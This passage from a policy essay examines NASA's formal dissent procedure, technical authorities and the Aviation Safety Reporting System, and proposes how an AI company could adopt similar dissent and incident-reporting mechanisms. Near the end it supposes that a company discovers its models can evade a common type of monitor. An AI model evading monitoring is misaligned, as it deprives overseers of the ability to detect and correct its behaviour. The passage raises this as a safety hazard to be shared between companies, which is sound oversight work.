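NASA responded to the Columbia board by creating "technical authorities" and protecting dissenting opinions, according to NASA (2013). Technical authorities are senior specialists in engineering, safety and health who report to NASA's leaders separately from the managers responsible for a project's budget and schedule. They also guide dissents through the system.

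According to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), an employee can formally dissent from a decision that is "not in the best interests of NASA" and important enough to need prompt review by higher management. Preferring another option is not enough. NASA's early training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, stated that a dissent needs a sound rationale and that the dissenter must specifically ask for this procedure.

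In a formal dissent at NASA, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and the consequences of each choice. The case then goes to the next level of management and technical authority. The dissenter can appeal the outcome level by level, up to the agency's administrator. If time is short, the two sides can argue the case in person and do the paperwork afterwards, which suits a launch better than a panel review that takes months.

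The written statement of agreed facts would have been useful in 1986, because people above the booster managers would have received it and could have asked why Thiokol had changed its recommendation overnight.

#### Evidence of its use

The training slides mention many cases in which dissent led to changes, but NASA doesn't seem to publish a count. Harrison noted that NASA measured the procedure's performance only through questions in its safety culture surveys. The best public evidence comes from launch reviews, but it is often unclear whether anyone in them used the written procedure.

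In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to recommend launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might still break off parts of its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely in July, though that does not prove Griffin was right. The important difference from Challenger is that Griffin knew who disagreed and why when he took the risk.

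In February 2009 a disagreement delayed the launch of the space shuttle Discovery. A valve had cracked on an earlier flight, and after a review of about 14 hours managers decided they didn't yet understand the risk well enough. Discovery flew the following month.

This kind of procedure depends on people being willing to start it. NASA's 2004 culture survey found that staff were much more willing to warn a colleague than a manager. In a later training page, *Dissenting Opinions*, NASA admits that people with technically sound views had gone unheard before accidents, and tells managers to seek out dissent instead of waiting for it. Rocha, who wrote a protest but didn't send it to the managers in charge, might have raised it with them if someone had asked.

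### Reporting honest mistakes in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

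The FAA, which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over receiving the reports in 1976. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but it never learns who sent a report unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

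#### What happens to a report

A pilot who sets her autopilot wrongly and climbs 400 feet above her assigned altitude can send NASA a report of what happened, with her name and telephone number on a separate strip. An analyst reads the report and may call her with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to her, and removes details from the report that could identify her or her airline. If the report reveals a hazard such as a misleading chart, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it. It also publishes many of the reports in a searchable database and the lessons in a monthly newsletter.

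If a controller has separately reported the pilot's error, the stamped strip protects her from a fine or suspension, provided that:

- she did not break the rule deliberately;
- the event involved no accident or crime and did not show that she was unfit to fly;
- the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she filed within ten days of the event, or of learning that she might have broken a rule.

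The protection is narrower than immunity because the FAA can still record the violation. It does not cover a pilot who knowingly takes off with too little fuel.

#### What the reports have changed

NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, and about 100,000 a year recently. Some lead to small local repairs, such as a clearer taxiway sign, and others have helped researchers. A NASA study published in 1981 found that more than 70% of the first 28,000 reports involved problems in passing information between people. Findings like this contributed to the training airlines now give crews in how to communicate and challenge a captain.

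But NASA cannot order anybody to act on a report. In late 2018, after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, several American pilots reported to ASRS that the aircraft had pitched down unexpectedly or that its manual was inadequate. Journalists found the reports in the public database after the second crash, in March 2019. The nose-down incidents probably had a different cause from the crashes, but the complaint about the manual was justified, because Boeing had omitted the system involved in both crashes.

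#### Why the reports are poor statistics

ASRS reports can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Pilots choose whether to report, and they have more reason to report a mistake if they know a controller saw it. The number of separate incidents reported is at best a minimum for the number that occurred. As with reports inside a company, the number of reports may rise only because people are reporting a larger share of what goes wrong.

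An AI company that set up a similar system could learn from it that staff sometimes switch off monitoring by accident, but it would have to check its logs to find out how often.

### What an AI company could copy

| Feature | NRC differing opinion | NASA formal dissent | ASRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Officials and a panel inside the agency | Higher managers and technical authorities inside the agency | NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots |
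| Reply | Written decision with reasons, and an appeal | Decision, and appeals up to the administrator | Proof of receipt, but no duty to fix the problem |
| Publication | Case file, if the filer asks and managers agree | No regular publication | Many reports, without names |
| Protection | Ban on reprisal | Ban on reprisal | No FAA penalty for many honest mistakes |

#### Without outside help

A company could adopt a duty to reply immediately. It could let a dissenter choose one of three reviewers, require both sides to agree on a summary of the dispute, and send appeals to a board committee. It should probably not copy the NRC's practice of having the head of the office that made the disputed decision rule first on the dissent. A decision-maker who rejects the reviewers' advice should explain why in writing to the dissenter and the board. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar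 rule for its drug reviewers, according to Harrison.

The process would have to be much faster, because the engineer's model ships in ten days and even the NRC's new target starts at 11 business days. She would do better with a right to withhold her agreement before the release, followed by a NASA-style hearing within two days. The release should wait for the answer, because otherwise the company could release the model first and reply later. The NRC's directive does not provide for such a pause automatically, so a disputed position can stay in effect while a panel reviews it.

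The company could also decide in advance who has the burden of proof. If the framework requires a current test, the manager who wants to skip it should have to show that the old result is good enough. The engineer would then only need to show the date of the last test.

Technical authorities are harder to copy, but a company could give a few senior safety specialists a budget set by the board and the power to withhold approval. A determined chief executive could probably take that power away, but not without the board noticing.

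Publishing dissents inside the company would have little downside. Harrison reports that the Food and Drug Administration's staff survey results improved after the agency made differing opinions more visible. Publishing dissents outside the company could expose a model's weaknesses, but the company could still publish how many there were, how long each took to resolve and how many changed a decision. That seems to be more than the NRC publishes.

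#### With an outside body

A company can promise not to discipline an engineer who reports that she accidentally ran a model without monitoring. But it takes a law or an agreement with the regulator to prevent the regulator from fining the company over the same mistake, or a court from demanding the report in a lawsuit.

An outside receiver of reports is also the best way to spread a warning between rivals. United's internal reporting system worked in 1974, but it didn't help the people on the TWA flight. If one AI company discovers that its models can evade a common type of monitor, its competitors need to know quickly. The receiver should not be the agency that imposes fines, or people will distrust it as they did the FAA in 1975. But it needs to be able to report dangers that a company refuses to fix directly to that agency, since companies can easily ignore an alert from a body with no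 powers.

Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of people fly aircraft in the United States, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so a report that describes an unusual training method may identify the company without naming it. The organization that receives the reports might have to withhold some until several companies have had the same problem, or share only the remedy.

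The NRC's demands on the owner of Millstone depended even more on an outside regulator's power to enforce them. An AI company can adopt a policy against retaliation, but it is unlikely to keep its best model off the market until its staff trust that policy.
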